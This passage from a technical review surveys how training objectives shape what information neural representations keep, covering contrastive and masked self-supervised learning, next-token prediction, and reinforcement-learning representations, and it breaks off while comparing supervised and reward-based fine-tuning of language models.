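- When a pair was two images with the same ImageNet label, the head's output beat the backbone on ImageNet.

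So the head loses whatever varies within the training pairs, and coming last does not by itself make it lose useful information. When images are paired by class label, what varies no longer includes anything needed to name the class. Bordes and colleagues also trained an image generator to rebuild photographs from each layer. In the rebuilt images of a golden retriever, the breed was lost in the last layers of the standard head but kept in every layer of the head trained on class pairs.

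Researchers usually discard the whole projection head after training, but another cut-off point sometimes works better. On satellite photographs of land use, the first layer of a standard SimCLR network's head worked better than the backbone. In rendered scenes with controlled lighting and pose, a probe predicted an object's rotation best from the backbone's fourth block and the colour of the light best from its third. Changing SimCLR's temperature considerably altered the accuracy obtained from the head's output, z, but barely affected the accuracy obtained from the backbone's output, h, so researchers can't judge one by measuring the other.

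Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Projection Head Is Secretly an Information Bottleneck*, give an information-theoretic account. Let Y be the label in a later task and R the target of the contrastive loss, and assume that information flows in one direction, from Y to the image, then to h, z and R. They prove that

I(Y;h) ≥ I(h;R) − I(h;z) + I(R;Y)

I(Y;h) ≤ I(Y;z) + H(h) − I(h;z).

H(h) is the entropy of h, so H(h) − I(h;z) is the information in h that z lacks. The upper bound therefore means that cutting off the head can gain at most the information that the head removed. Ouyang and colleagues conclude from the lower bound that a good head should pass on the information needed for the contrastive loss and filter out everything else. They penalised an estimate of I(h;z) during training, and in other runs restricted z to discrete or sparse values. Both changes improved classification from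 h on small and medium-sized image datasets.

The experiments support that advice better than the inequalities do. Replacing the head of a finished network with one that discards more information may change the bounds, but it leaves h and I(Y;h) unchanged. A lossy head can only help by changing how the backbone trains, which the inequalities don't describe. Ouyang and colleagues also estimated the information terms with a substitute based on similarities between examples, so the usual doubts about such estimates apply.

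### When training separates content from style

von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, asked when agreement training removes exactly what the alterations vary. They suppose that some process f generates an image from content variables c, which the alterations never change, and style variables s, which they may change. The theorem closest to practice also assumes that:

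- f is smooth and reversible, so the image determines c and s
- almost every combination of values of c and s is possible
- every style variable has some chance of changing, over a continuous range of values
- the encoder g has one output slot per content variable, with values between 0 and 1.

Training minimises

average of ‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x)),

where x̃ is an altered version of x and H is the differential entropy, which is largest when the outputs spread evenly over their range. Under these assumptions, every smooth encoder that reaches the minimum is a reversible function of the content alone. It keeps everything about c and depends on nothing else.

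The proof starts with an encoder that does as well as possible on both terms. It extracts c and rescales it so that the outputs are spread evenly over their range, which maximises the entropy. Altering the image leaves the output unchanged, so the distance is zero. Any other minimiser must match this encoder on both terms. It therefore cannot depend on a style variable anywhere, because the alterations would then sometimes change its output and the distance would not be zero. It also cannot merge different values of c, because its outputs could not then cover the range evenly. SimCLR's loss approximates this objective when the batch is very large, because pushing the outputs for different images apart raises the entropy.

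A representation that depends only on content can still contain information about style if the two are related in the data. Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested this on artificial data with five content and five style variables. They measured how much of the variance in each variable a nonlinear regression could explain from the representation.

| How the variables relate | Content explained | Style explained |
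|---|---|---|
| All independent, every style variable changes | 100% | 7% |
| All independent, each style variable changes 75% of the time | 100% | 6% |
| Related within content and within style | 98% | 37% |
| The same, and style also depends on content | 99% | 80% |

The 80% figure is compatible with the theorem. The 37% figure is harder to explain, because style did not depend on content in that run. It suggests that the trained encoder did not reach the ideal minimum.

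They also rendered images of seven kinds of object under coloured lights. A network trained on small random crops encoded the background hue perfectly but identified the object only 14% of the time, no better than chance. When they added colour distortion, the network identified the object 100% of the time and its encoding explained only 2% of the variance in background hue. The first network had used the same colour shortcut described earlier, but here they also measured every other property of the scene.

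Cropping shifts objects around the frame, but with both alterations, the representation still explained 69% of the variance in the object's position. So it is hard to design an alteration of pixels that removes one chosen fact about a scene. In another run, the researchers changed only the positions of the object and the light before rendering. The colour of the light was the same in both views, which makes it content, yet the representation explained none of its variance, presumably because the network could tell images apart using easier clues. In practice, agreement training may drop shared facts that it should keep according to the theorem.

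### Rewarding sensitivity

If the colour of a flower matters later, making the representation ignore colour is a mistake. Dangovski, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Equivariant Contrastive Learning*, keep chosen facts by adding a second loss:

contrastive loss + λ·(error in predicting which alteration the image underwent),

where λ sets the strength of the second term. The backbone can lower that term only if its representation reveals the alteration. On CIFAR-10, they started with a version of SimCLR that used cropping alone and tried other alterations in both roles. Ignoring horizontal flips and greyscale improved accuracy, while ignoring rotations, vertical flips, blur or inverted colours reduced it. With each of these alterations, making the network detect it had the opposite effect. With rotation prediction added, SimCLR reached 72.5% with a linear classifier on ImageNet.

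*Augmentation-aware Self-supervised Learning with Conditioned Projector* (Przewięźlikowski, Pyla and colleagues, 2023) keeps the loss unchanged and gives the head a description of the alteration. Suppose an image has hue 40 and an alteration shifts it by 25. Without the description, the head receives a view with hue 65 and can't separate the image's own hue from the shift. If it also receives the number 25, it can subtract the shift and recover 40, which both views share and which helps distinguish this image from others. Because hue now helps lower the loss, training encourages the backbone to keep it.

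To check that the head uses the descriptions, they gave it false ones for 5,000 pairs of views. The similarity between matching views fell.

### Filling in hidden pixels

A masked autoencoder learns to predict the pixels in hidden patches of an image, usually by minimising squared error. The best prediction for a pixel is then its average value given the information the network has retained, and the remaining loss is the variance around that average. Retaining a piece of information therefore reduces the loss by the amount of variance it explains in the hidden pixels. The colour of a bird's eye explains almost none of this variance, even when it identifies the species, whereas the brightness of a sky that fills half the image explains a lot.

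An ordinary autoencoder must reproduce the same pixels it receives, so storing a photograph's random grain lowers its loss. Storing the grain doesn't help a masked autoencoder predict the hidden patches, because random grain in the visible patches carries no information about them.

Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPA) instead predict a network's representation of the hidden region, so the loss never involves pixels. A linear example shows the difference. Suppose the network can keep only one of two features of the visible region, each of which predicts its own counterpart in the hidden region.

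| | Lighting | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the hidden counterpart, in pixels | 25 | 1 |
| Correlation between visible and hidden | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Pixel variance explained (correlation² × variance) | 9 | 0.81 |
| Share of variance explained (correlation²) | 36% | 81% |

Pixel error falls most if the slot holds lighting, since 9 is more than 0.81. If the target is instead a representation whose slots all have variance 1, the error depends on how predictable each feature is and not on its size in pixels, so it falls most if the slot holds shape. In general, pixel error favours large features, while predicting a representation of fixed scale favours predictable ones.

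Fixing the scale, or a similar constraint, is essential because the network could otherwise output the same constant for every image and predict it perfectly. Even with such a constraint, the network can drop a predictable fact from both the prediction and the target without raising the loss, because it helps to produce its own targets. A masked autoencoder can't do this because its targets are the hidden pixels, which stay the same as the network learns.

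Real networks can encode both lighting and shape, so the objective in the example favours one without forcing the network to discard the other. Measurements of masked autoencoders show that networks trained to reconstruct pixels can still organise images by class.

### How the result differs from training on labels

*Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?* (Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues, 2021) trained one ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR and another with labels, then compared their layers using centred kernel alignment. Each block of a ResNet adds its output to a running total. These totals were arranged similarly in the two networks through most of their depth and diverged quickly only in the last group of blocks. However, beyond the earliest layers, the outputs that the blocks added were rather different.

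In those last layers, each network's representations changed to fit its own objective. SimCLR's representations of two altered versions of the same images became much more alike, while the arrangement of the supervised network's representations came to match the class labels much more closely. Probes for the class improved with depth in both networks, so learning to ignore alterations also made the classes easier to detect. Training on class labels did not make the supervised network invariant to those alterations to the same degree.

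Centred kernel alignment can miss faint details, but the result is consistent with the tunnel experiments, where most of the effects specific to an objective also appeared near the end of the network.

In *Reverse Engineering Self-Supervised Learning*, Ben-Shaul, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues looked for neural collapse in networks trained without labels. They used VICReg, which pulls two views of an image together and prevents a constant output by requiring each output dimension to vary across images and different dimensions to be uncorrelated. On CIFAR-100, the views of each training image clustered so tightly that the nearest image centre almost always identified the image a view came from, as though each image were its own class. The nearest class centre identified the correct one of the 100 real classes about 41% of the time.

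Views of the same image clustered early in training, and this clustering then levelled off. Clustering by class kept improving, apparently because of the loss terms that keep the slots varied and uncorrelated. This fits the account of content and style, since the alterations never change what an object is.

A cluster can be wide in some directions and narrow in those that matter for a decision. Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, measure the two separately. Let μᵢ and μⱼ be the average representations of two classes, d the distance between them, u the direction from one to the other and Σᵢ the spread of class i. The directional measure is

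Ṽ = uᵀΣᵢu / d²,

the variance along the line between the averages, relative to its squared length. The older measure, V, adds up the variance of both classes in every direction and divides by d². Suppose that one slot holds the class as +1 or −1 with variance 0.1, and another holds an irrelevant number with variance 1. Then Ṽ is 0.025, but V is 0.55.

Luthra and colleagues trained networks with four methods, including SimCLR, VICReg and a masked autoencoder, for 1,000 passes through a subset of ImageNet. Ṽ fell from about 0.5–2 to about 0.03–0.13, while V fell only modestly and in some cases rose for a while. Most of the remaining variation was at right angles to the line that separates the classes.

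Low Ṽ is enough for a classifier that picks the nearest class average to work well. If the averages are accurate, it errs only when an image lies more than d/2 from its own class average in the direction of the other. A standard inequality limits the probability of this to 4Ṽ/(1 + 4Ṽ), which is between about 11% and 33% for the final values above. This is the tightest limit possible from the variance alone, but actual errors may be much rarer.

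The variation left in other directions can serve other tasks. Luthra and colleagues proved that if two balanced and unrelated ways of labelling the same images both have low Ṽ, and the gaps between their class averages are of similar size, the lines that separate their classes must be nearly perpendicular. In small artificial images that varied in colour, background, shape and size, the lines for different properties started out substantially aligned and became nearly perpendicular during training. A representation can therefore hold many facts without one interfering with the readout of another. Supervised collapse tends to remove the facts that the labels don't require.

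Self-supervised features are better than supervised ones for some later tasks and worse for others. In Chen and colleagues' comparison of large ImageNet networks, a linear classifier was slightly more accurate on SimCLR's features than on supervised features for food (76.9% against 75.2%), but clearly less accurate for car models (60.0% against 68.8%) and bird species (48.4% against 56.4%).

### Next-token prediction

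A language model's loss is −log of the probability it gives to each actual next token. The probability of a whole document is the product of its next-token probabilities, so the losses add up to −log of the document's probability. As *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) sets out, it follows that for documents of n tokens,

n × (average loss per token) = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

Here p is the true distribution of documents, q is the model's, H(p) is the entropy of the documents, and the KL divergence measures how far q is from p. H(p) is fixed, so the loss is lowest only when the model gives every possible document the right probability. A fact about the text so far is irrelevant only if no possible continuation depends on it. For example, whether a character is left-handed rarely affects the next word, but it does when she picks up a pen.

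Keeping a fact can barely lower the loss, however. A fact that saves 10 bits once in every million tokens lowers the average loss by 0.00001 bits per token. Weight decay and competition for the network's limited capacity can outweigh such a small gain, so a network can still fail to keep rare facts even when almost all information is relevant to its objective.

It is also unclear at first how the model could learn to record left-handedness at a word where it doesn't affect the next one. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, split the training gradient into three parts that add up exactly to the whole. For the internal state at a given position and layer, they are:

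- **Direct learning.** The state affects the prediction of the very next token.
- **Pre-caching.** Later positions read the state through attention, so their losses send gradients back to it.
- **Circuit sharing.** The model applies the same weights at every position, so a computation learned where it is useful also runs where it isn't.

In the two-slot example, a readout weight of zero cut off the only gradient to b. In a transformer, gradients can still flow through the other two routes when the next token doesn't depend on a fact.

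They tested this with a model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The legal moves depend on some squares of the current position and not on others. Linear probes recovered the irrelevant squares better than chance but worse than the relevant ones, and the gap widened in deeper layers. Rofin and colleagues then repeated the training run and measured how far each part of the gradient had pushed the model towards its final representation of the squares. These are 95% confidence intervals, where a higher number means a stronger push:

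| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect legal moves | Squares that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | 2.9 to 12.4 | −4.7 to 2.7 |
| Pre-caching | −2.0 to 0.7 | 0.6 to 3.1 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.8 to 12.5 | 2.9 to 9.9 |

As expected, direct learning had no detectable effect on the irrelevant squares. The network seems to have preserved information about them mostly through circuit sharing.

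Pre-caching matters more for some kinds of text. When Rofin and colleagues blocked it in small models trained on children's stories, the loss rose from 2.53 to 3.29, but probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations did about as well as before. Predicting the immediate next word is apparently enough to teach simple syntax. Tasks that need two steps of attention require more, and models without pre-caching never learned one artificial task of this kind.

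Even information about the next token changes form with depth. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes linear maps (each with a constant added) trained to read this information from the layers of eight models with 1 to 32 billion weights. The information was present from the earliest layers, but it did not line up with the directions that the model's final readout uses. Applying that readout to an early layer would therefore underestimate what the layer holds.

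A different limit appears when a decoder has only one state to work from. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* tests how well a decoder can be fitted to rebuild 512 tokens of text from a frozen, trained encoder's last-layer state at the last token. Some of the encoders were transformers and others were masked mixers, a related architecture. The table shows the share of tokens the decoder rebuilt correctly.

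| How the encoder was trained | Transformer | Masked mixer |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Next-token prediction | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| Reconstruction of the text | 33.5% | 77.0% |

A decoder could rebuild only slightly more of a text after next-token training than with random weights, but much more after the model was trained to reconstruct the text. Larger models did not do much better. With a Llama model of about a billion weights, the decoder rebuilt 35% of the tokens in a 16-token text but only 5% in a 512-token text.

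Nikolaou and colleagues' exact recovery of prompts doesn't contradict this, because it used the states at every position. When a model can attend to all earlier positions, packing the whole text into the latest one does little to improve its predictions, so the text stays spread across the positions. The last state still differs for every prompt, but a decoder given a realistic amount of training can use little of that difference.

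A model can keep much more information in a few states if the loss rewards doing so. The same paper trained models that could read earlier passages only through compressed states. After ordinary next-token training, such a model predicted the tokens of a repeated passage with 43.7% accuracy, hardly better than its 43.2% on ordinary text, so it made almost no use of the first copy. Adding a loss for copying raised accuracy on repeated passages to 86.1% and lowered accuracy on ordinary text by about one point, to 42.1%.

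## Reinforcement learning from scratch: value objectives and policy objectives

Labels, altered views and next tokens give a network a target for every input. In reinforcement learning, the network receives only a numerical reward, often many steps after the choices that led to it. The networks in this section start from random weights, whereas developers train language models with rewards only after pretraining.

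Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set out the standard framework, called a Markov decision process. At each step, the agent is in a state s and takes an action a. It receives a reward r(s,a) and moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s,a,s′). A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the total reward from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

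r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1. The value V(s) is the average return from state s under a given policy, and the action value Q(s,a) is the average return if the agent first takes action a in s and then follows that policy. V* and Q* are the values under the best possible policy.

Value-based methods such as DQN train a network to output Q for every action, and the agent takes the action with the highest Q. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO train a network, called the actor, to output action probabilities, raising the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. PPO also trains a critic to estimate V, which serves as that expectation.

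### Several ways to be irrelevant

*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. It accepts or rejects each part and earns more for a correct decision than for a mistake. Accepting a defective part ends the episode early.

The best action depends on whether the current part is defective, but not on how many parts remain. V* depends on how many parts remain, because each one is another chance to earn reward. It does not depend on whether the current part is defective, because the best policy decides correctly either way. Q* depends on both. An agent given only V* could do no better than reject every part, which keeps the episode going.

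Researchers define irrelevant information by which states a representation may merge, or map to the same point. *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) gives the conditions for merging states when the representation must preserve the best actions or the action values. *Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) explains how stricter conditions relate to one another.

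| Merged states must have the same | What the representation may lose |
|---|---|
| Best action | How much reward is still to come |
| Q* for every action | When the reward will come |
| Rewards and next merged states, for every action | Details that never affect rewards |
| Rewards and next observations, for every action | Details that predict neither |

Each condition implies the ones above it, but the reverse need not hold. For example, with γ = 0.9, a reward of 0.9 now and a reward of 1 on the next step give the same Q*, so a representation that only has to predict Q* can merge the two situations, while one that has to predict each reward cannot.

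### Two cells that are mirror images

The third condition in the table is called bisimulation. Two states s and t are bisimilar if, for every action a, r(s,a) = r(t,a) and the probability of moving into each group of bisimilar states is the same from both. *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) gave an algorithm that groups bisimilar states into a smaller problem whose solution also solves the original.

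Bisimulation misses some obvious symmetries. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) illustrates this with a two-by-two grid. The agent starts at the bottom left and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the top right. Moving up from the bottom-right cell reaches the goal, but moving up from the top-left cell hits a wall. The same action has different results, so the two cells are not bisimilar.

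They are still mirror images. A reflection across the diagonal from start to goal swaps the two cells, and it also swaps up with right and down with left:

| From the bottom right | From the top left | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Right | Goal, reward 1 |
| Right | Up | Stays in place |
| Left | Down | Back to the start |
| Down | Left | Stays in place |

An MDP homomorphism allows this relabelling of actions. If σ maps states to states and τ maps actions to actions, the symmetry must satisfy

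P(s,a,s′) = P(σ(s), τ(a), σ(s′)) and r(s,a) = r(σ(s), τ(a)).

The reflection satisfies both equations, so the two cells merge. The reduced problem has 3 states instead of 4, and 8 state-action pairs instead of 16.

With γ = 0.9, V* is 1 in both mirror-image cells and 0.9 at the start. But Q* for moving up is 1 at the bottom right and 0.9 at the top left, and for moving right these values are swapped. A DQN has a separate output for each action, so its readout needs information about which of the two cells the agent is in. The start and the bottom-right cell share a best action (up) but differ in value, so grouping states by best action gives a different result from grouping them by symmetry.

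### One maze, two arrangements

Halvagal and colleagues looked for these groupings in trained networks. Their task was a branching maze, originally built for mice, in which the agent makes six left-or-right choices to reach a goal. Each state was an image of the maze from above. They trained one network with DQN and another with PPO, and both learned to solve the maze. Each network had two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers of 128 units, and the architectures differed only in their readouts.

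They then recorded the activations for every state, subtracted the average, and computed the cosine similarity of every pair. In the DQN network, states that are equivalent under the maze's symmetry had similar representations, while states that only share a best action did not stand out much. The PPO network showed the opposite pattern. PPO's actor and critic use the same layers, so the policy objective seems to have outweighed the critic's. The critic's value estimates were also less accurate than DQN's.

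Of all state pairs, 2.4% are symmetric and 30% share a best action. Only 5% of the pairs that share a best action are symmetric, so symmetry can't explain why PPO represents states with the same best action similarly.

Of the symmetric pairs, 62% share a best action. Halvagal and colleagues use this overlap to explain why same-action states are slightly similar in DQN, but the effect there should be small, because symmetric pairs make up only 5% of same-action pairs, compared with 2.4% of all pairs. The effect should be larger in PPO. If PPO arranged states purely by best action, symmetric pairs should look more alike than average, because they share a best action about twice as often as other pairs. They didn't, so something besides the best action must also affect how PPO arranges states.

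DQN and PPO also differ in how they collect data. DQN learns from stored past experience, while PPO learns only from what its current policy does. To separate the effect of this difference from that of the objective, the researchers trained a third network with Deep SARSA, which learns action values like DQN but uses data from its current policy like PPO. On a smaller maze, where they also retrained the other two networks, SARSA's representations resembled DQN's, which supports the view that the objective matters more than the source of the data. However, they gave SARSA extra reward based on distance to the goal to help it learn. Symmetric states are equally far from the goal, so the extra reward may itself have contributed to the grouping.

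### Similar does not mean merged

Halvagal and colleagues describe their networks as invariant to these symmetries, but they measured the representations only with cosine similarity. They trained no probe or decoder, so their results show how the networks arrange states but not what information the networks have lost. As with CKA, similarity can be high even when the representations contain a weaker signal that a probe could detect.

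The maze results show that the DQN does not completely remove the difference between mirror-image states. Since 62% of symmetric pairs share a best action, the other 38% need different ones. The network solved the maze using only its last hidden layer's activations, so that layer must distinguish at least the pairs in that 38% that the agent meets on its way to the goal. The similarity scores are consistent with a layer that represents value strongly and the difference between mirror-image states weakly.

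### Other games and transfer

The same contrast appeared, less clearly, in two other tasks. In Cartpole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and each state has a left-right mirror image. Both networks represented states with the same action similarly, but only DQN represented mirror-image states as more similar than random pairs. In the video game Pong, where the symmetry is between top and bottom, DQN showed a slight similarity between mirror images and PPO showed none. PPO's grouping by action appeared only in the later layers and was strongest in the actor's own layers. This is consistent with the supervised networks, where the effects of the objective were concentrated near the output.

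Halvagal and colleagues expected symmetry to be more reusable than a grouping by action. They trained agents on one Atari game for 10 million steps, replaced the readout, and continued training on another game. The table compares these agents' final scores with those of agents trained only on the second game, averaged over three runs.

| First game → second game | DQN, second game only | DQN, both games | PPO, second game only | PPO, both games |
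|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong → Breakout | 4.15 | 4.90 | 5.13 | 4.73 |
| Space Invaders → Breakout | 4.15 | 5.45 | 5.13 | 5.06 |
| Breakout → Pong | 11.78 | 12.69 | 2.12 | −1.67 |
| Space Invaders → Pong | 11.78 | 5.89 | 2.12 | −2.05 |
| Breakout → Space Invaders | 19.27 | 19.29 | 15.72 | 15.17 |
| Pong → Space Invaders | 19.27 | 20.17 | 15.72 | 16.82 |

Training first on another game raised DQN's score in five of six cases and PPO's in one. But only one of DQN's gains, from Space Invaders to Breakout, exceeded the scores' standard deviations. The researchers note that DQN's one large loss came when the axis of symmetry changed between games, but the axis also changes from Breakout to Pong, where DQN's score rose slightly. They describe the link between symmetry and transfer as a correlation and suggest testing it by training PPO with an added loss that rewards symmetry.

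### What separate actors and critics keep

Garcin and colleagues estimated information directly. They trained PPO on Procgen, a set of 16 games whose levels a program generates, either with one representation for both actor and critic or with a separate network for each. These are the changes from the shared representation:

| Information about | Separate actor | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
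| Future reward | +37% | +41% |
| The action taken between two consecutive steps | +23% | −48% |
| The representation at the next step | −96% | +324% |

The last row matches the assembly line. An ideal actor there stores only "accept" or "reject", which gives no information about the next part. An ideal critic stores something like the number of parts remaining, which almost determines the number it will store next. Knowing the level helps the critic because the number of parts varies between levels, but it can lead the actor to memorise answers to particular levels. Garcin and colleagues proved an upper limit on the gap between an agent's performance on training levels and on new ones, and this limit grows with the square root of the actor's information about the level.

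These figures come closer to measuring lost information than cosine similarity does, but they are based on distances between nearest neighbours, so a large source of variation can mask a small one. A probe might still recover some of the information the actor appears to lack.

A separate actor has no loss that trains it to predict future reward, so Garcin and colleagues looked for another source of its 37% gain in information about future reward and traced it to the data. The critic's estimates influence which actions training reinforces, and the resulting policy led the agent to observations that contained more of this information. The share that the actor extracted didn't change significantly. An agent's objective therefore affects what information reaches the network, whereas a classifier's labels don't change which photographs it sees.

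### Which predictions keep enough for control

Rewards are often too rare to train a large network efficiently, so researchers add objectives that make the representation predictive. Rakelly and colleagues examined three such objectives, assuming each could be maximised perfectly.

| Objective | Quantity to maximise | Enough for control? |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | I(Z_{t+1}; Z_t, A_t) | Yes, for any reward |
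| State-only | I(Z_{t+k}; Z_t) | Not always |
| Inverse | I(A_t; Z_{t+k} \| Z_t) | Not always |

The proof for the forward objective shows that if Z_t and A_t are as informative as possible about future representations, they are also as informative as possible about the return. Knowing the full state then adds nothing to the estimate of the return, and Q is the average return.

A problem with four states, s₀ to s₃, shows how the state-only objective fails. From s₀ and s₃, the agent moves to either s₁ or s₂, and from those it moves back to s₀ or s₃. Only s₂ gives a reward. The action that leads to s₂ from s₀ leads to s₁ from s₃, so the agent must tell s₀ and s₃ apart.

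Suppose the data come from an agent that picks its two actions at random. With all four states distinct, the next state has an entropy of 2 bits, and knowing the current state leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so the state-only objective equals 1 bit. Merging s₀ and s₃ lowers the entropy to 1.5 bits and the remaining uncertainty to 0.5 bits on average, so the objective is still 1 bit. The merged representation scores as well as the full one, but an agent that uses it gets only half the best possible return. The forward objective includes the action and falls from 2 bits to 1 when the states merge, so it penalises merging them.

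The inverse objective trains a representation to predict which action led from one state to another, so the representation can maximise the objective while omitting everything the agent doesn't control. A self-driving car trained this way might not represent the colour of a traffic light. Rakelly and colleagues proved that also requiring the representation to predict the immediate reward doesn't solve the problem.

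They tested both failures in a simple video game in which a paddle catches falling fruit. They trained encoders on 50,000 steps of random play, froze them, and trained agents on the resulting representations. A decoder located the fruit poorly from the inverse representation, and agents trained on that representation learned more slowly and scored lower. In a second version, the agent had to open a gripper to catch the fruit. A decoder using the state-only representation did about as well as chance at detecting whether the gripper was open, because under random play the gripper's current position doesn't help predict its next one. The forward representation worked in both games.

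A forward representation can drop random noise that changes at every step, but it must keep anything predictable, even if no reward depends on it. As a result, it retains the information the agent needs, along with some that the agent doesn't need.

### Adding self-prediction or reconstruction

A self-predictive loss trains the network to predict its own next representation. If f is the encoder and g the predictor, the loss is

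‖g(f(s), a) − f(s′)‖².

As with JEPA, something else must rule out a constant f. Ni and colleagues showed that learning Q* is enough in principle. If the representation z determines Q* and the chances of each next representation z′, it also determines the expected reward:

r(z,a) = Q*(z,a) − γ·E[max Q*(z′,a′)],

where the maximum is over the next action a′. Everything on the right depends only on z and a. The two losses together therefore ask for the bisimulation condition, even though neither predicts the reward directly. In terms of the table near the start, self-prediction moves the agent from the second row to the third. Reconstructing or predicting observations moves it to the fourth, since the network must then keep whatever helps predict what the agent will see.

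In practice, the constant solution is still a danger. On simulated robots, Ni and colleagues measured how many independent directions a 50-number representation used. When gradients could flow through the target f(s′) as well as the prediction, the count fell well below 50 and the agents scored lower. Treating the target as fixed during each step reduced the problem.

They also added between 16 and 256 random numbers to the robots' observations. As the noise grew, agents trained to predict observations got worse much faster than self-predictive ones, as expected, because their loss includes the noise. But agents trained on reward alone did worse than both, although their loss never required them to represent the noise. So a network may not learn to ignore information efficiently even when its objective allows it to.

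On 20 tasks that gave reward only on success, predicting observations worked best, self-prediction came next, and training on reward alone did worst. Until the agent first succeeds, all rewards are zero, so a network that outputs zero for every input has no error.

Whether self-prediction keeps a fact also depends on whether the predictor receives the action. For example, suppose an agent can either leave a light alone or switch it. If "on" is coded as +1 and "off" as −1, leaving the light alone multiplies its state by 1 and switching it multiplies its state by −1. When the agent picks between the two actions at random with equal probability, the average multiplier is zero, so the current state doesn't help predict the next one unless the predictor also receives the action, in which case it can predict the next state exactly.

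Khetarpal, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *A Unifying Framework for Action-Conditional Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning*, proved a general version for linear encoders, under strong assumptions that include a random policy and symmetric transition probabilities. Each feature of the state has a multiplier D for each action. Without the action, self-prediction favours features for which the squared average of D is large. With the action, it favours those with a large average of D². The two are related by

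average of D² = (average of D)² + variance of D.

For the light, these terms are 1, 0 and 1. The variance measures how much a feature's future depends on the action, which is the information the state-only objective lost about the gripper. Training with the action also gave better results overall in deep networks. A representation trained with only the variance term was good for judging how much better one action is than another, but poor for control, because it lacked features needed to estimate value.

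### What probes find in trained agents

A network trained to predict its environment unsurprisingly keeps details of it. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) probed IRIS and DIAMOND, two networks that learn to simulate video games. In Pong, a linear probe explained 97% of the variance in the ball's position from IRIS and 98% from DIAMOND. In one of DIAMOND's later layers on another game, a linear probe failed completely, while a nonlinear probe explained 91% of the variance.

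Reward alone can also lead a network to store more than its next action requires. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained blind agents that sensed only their own movement to reach a given point in simulated houses. The agents earned reward for getting closer to the goal and for reaching it, and they succeeded 95% of the time in houses they had never entered.

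A linear probe detected from an agent's memory whether its last action had caused a collision, with 98% accuracy, although the agent had no collision sensor. Ten of the memory's 3,072 numbers were enough for 96% accuracy. A decoder was also trained to draw a floor plan from the memory at the end of each journey. Its drawings overlapped the real floor plans by 32.5% on average, compared with 12.5% for an untrained agent that followed the same route. The agent could earn no more reward by then, so this is evidence that agents keep information after it stops being useful. Collisions and walls had mattered earlier in the journey, so the result doesn't show that agents store facts that never mattered.

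To test whether another network could use the first agent's memory, the researchers gave it to a second agent at the start of the same journey. The second agent scored 85% for route efficiency, compared with 62.9% for the first. That was about 13 points higher than with an empty memory or one from an untrained agent. The second agent took shortcuts and skipped the first agent's detours.

The memory seemed to contain less about those detours. Another decoder, used to reconstruct the agent's past positions, made larger errors where the agent had wandered in a loop than on the rest of the route. Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the agent forgets detours. But a decoder can also guess an ordinary stretch more easily than a loop, so the larger errors don't prove that the information is gone.

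When they repeated the floor-plan test on agents with a depth camera, they found no conclusive evidence of a map. They suspect that vision offers an easier solution, so training no longer pushes the agents to build one. Both kinds of agent were rewarded for the same task, so what an agent stores depends on what it can sense as well as on what earns reward.

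## Fine-tuning a language model by imitation and by reward

A language model has already learned from an enormous amount of text before fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), unlike an agent that starts from random weights and must learn everything from reward. The question is which parts of the model's knowledge each objective disturbs. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate answers written by people or another model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and receives a reward for each.

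### Two updates for one question

Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model gives to answer y after prompt x. The gradient ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises that probability fastest. Each objective moves the weights along an average:

| Objective | What it averages | Where the answers y come from |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | ∇ log π(y\|x) | Text from outside |
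| Reinforcement learning | A(x,y)·∇ log π(y\|x) | The model's own samples |

The advantage, A(x,y), measures how far the reward for answer y is above or below the average for prompt x. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate text from an outside source, while reinforcement learning changes the probabilities of text the model already produces.

Suppose the prompt is "2 + 2 =" and the model chooses among four answers by giving each a score. Let π(y) be the probability it gives to answer y. The outside author wrote "four", so one supervised step raises that answer's score in proportion to 1 − π(y) and lowers every other answer's score in proportion to π(y). If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, reinforcement learning changes each score in proportion to π(y)·(R(y) − R̄), where R(y) is the answer's reward and R̄ is the average reward, here 0.7.

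| Answer | Starting probability | Supervised push | Reinforcement push |
|---|---|---|---|
| "4" | 0.6 | −0.60 | +0.18 |
| "four" | 0.1 | +0.90 | +0.03 |
| "5" | 0.2 | −0.20 | −0.14 |
| "five" | 0.1 | −0.10 | −0.07 |

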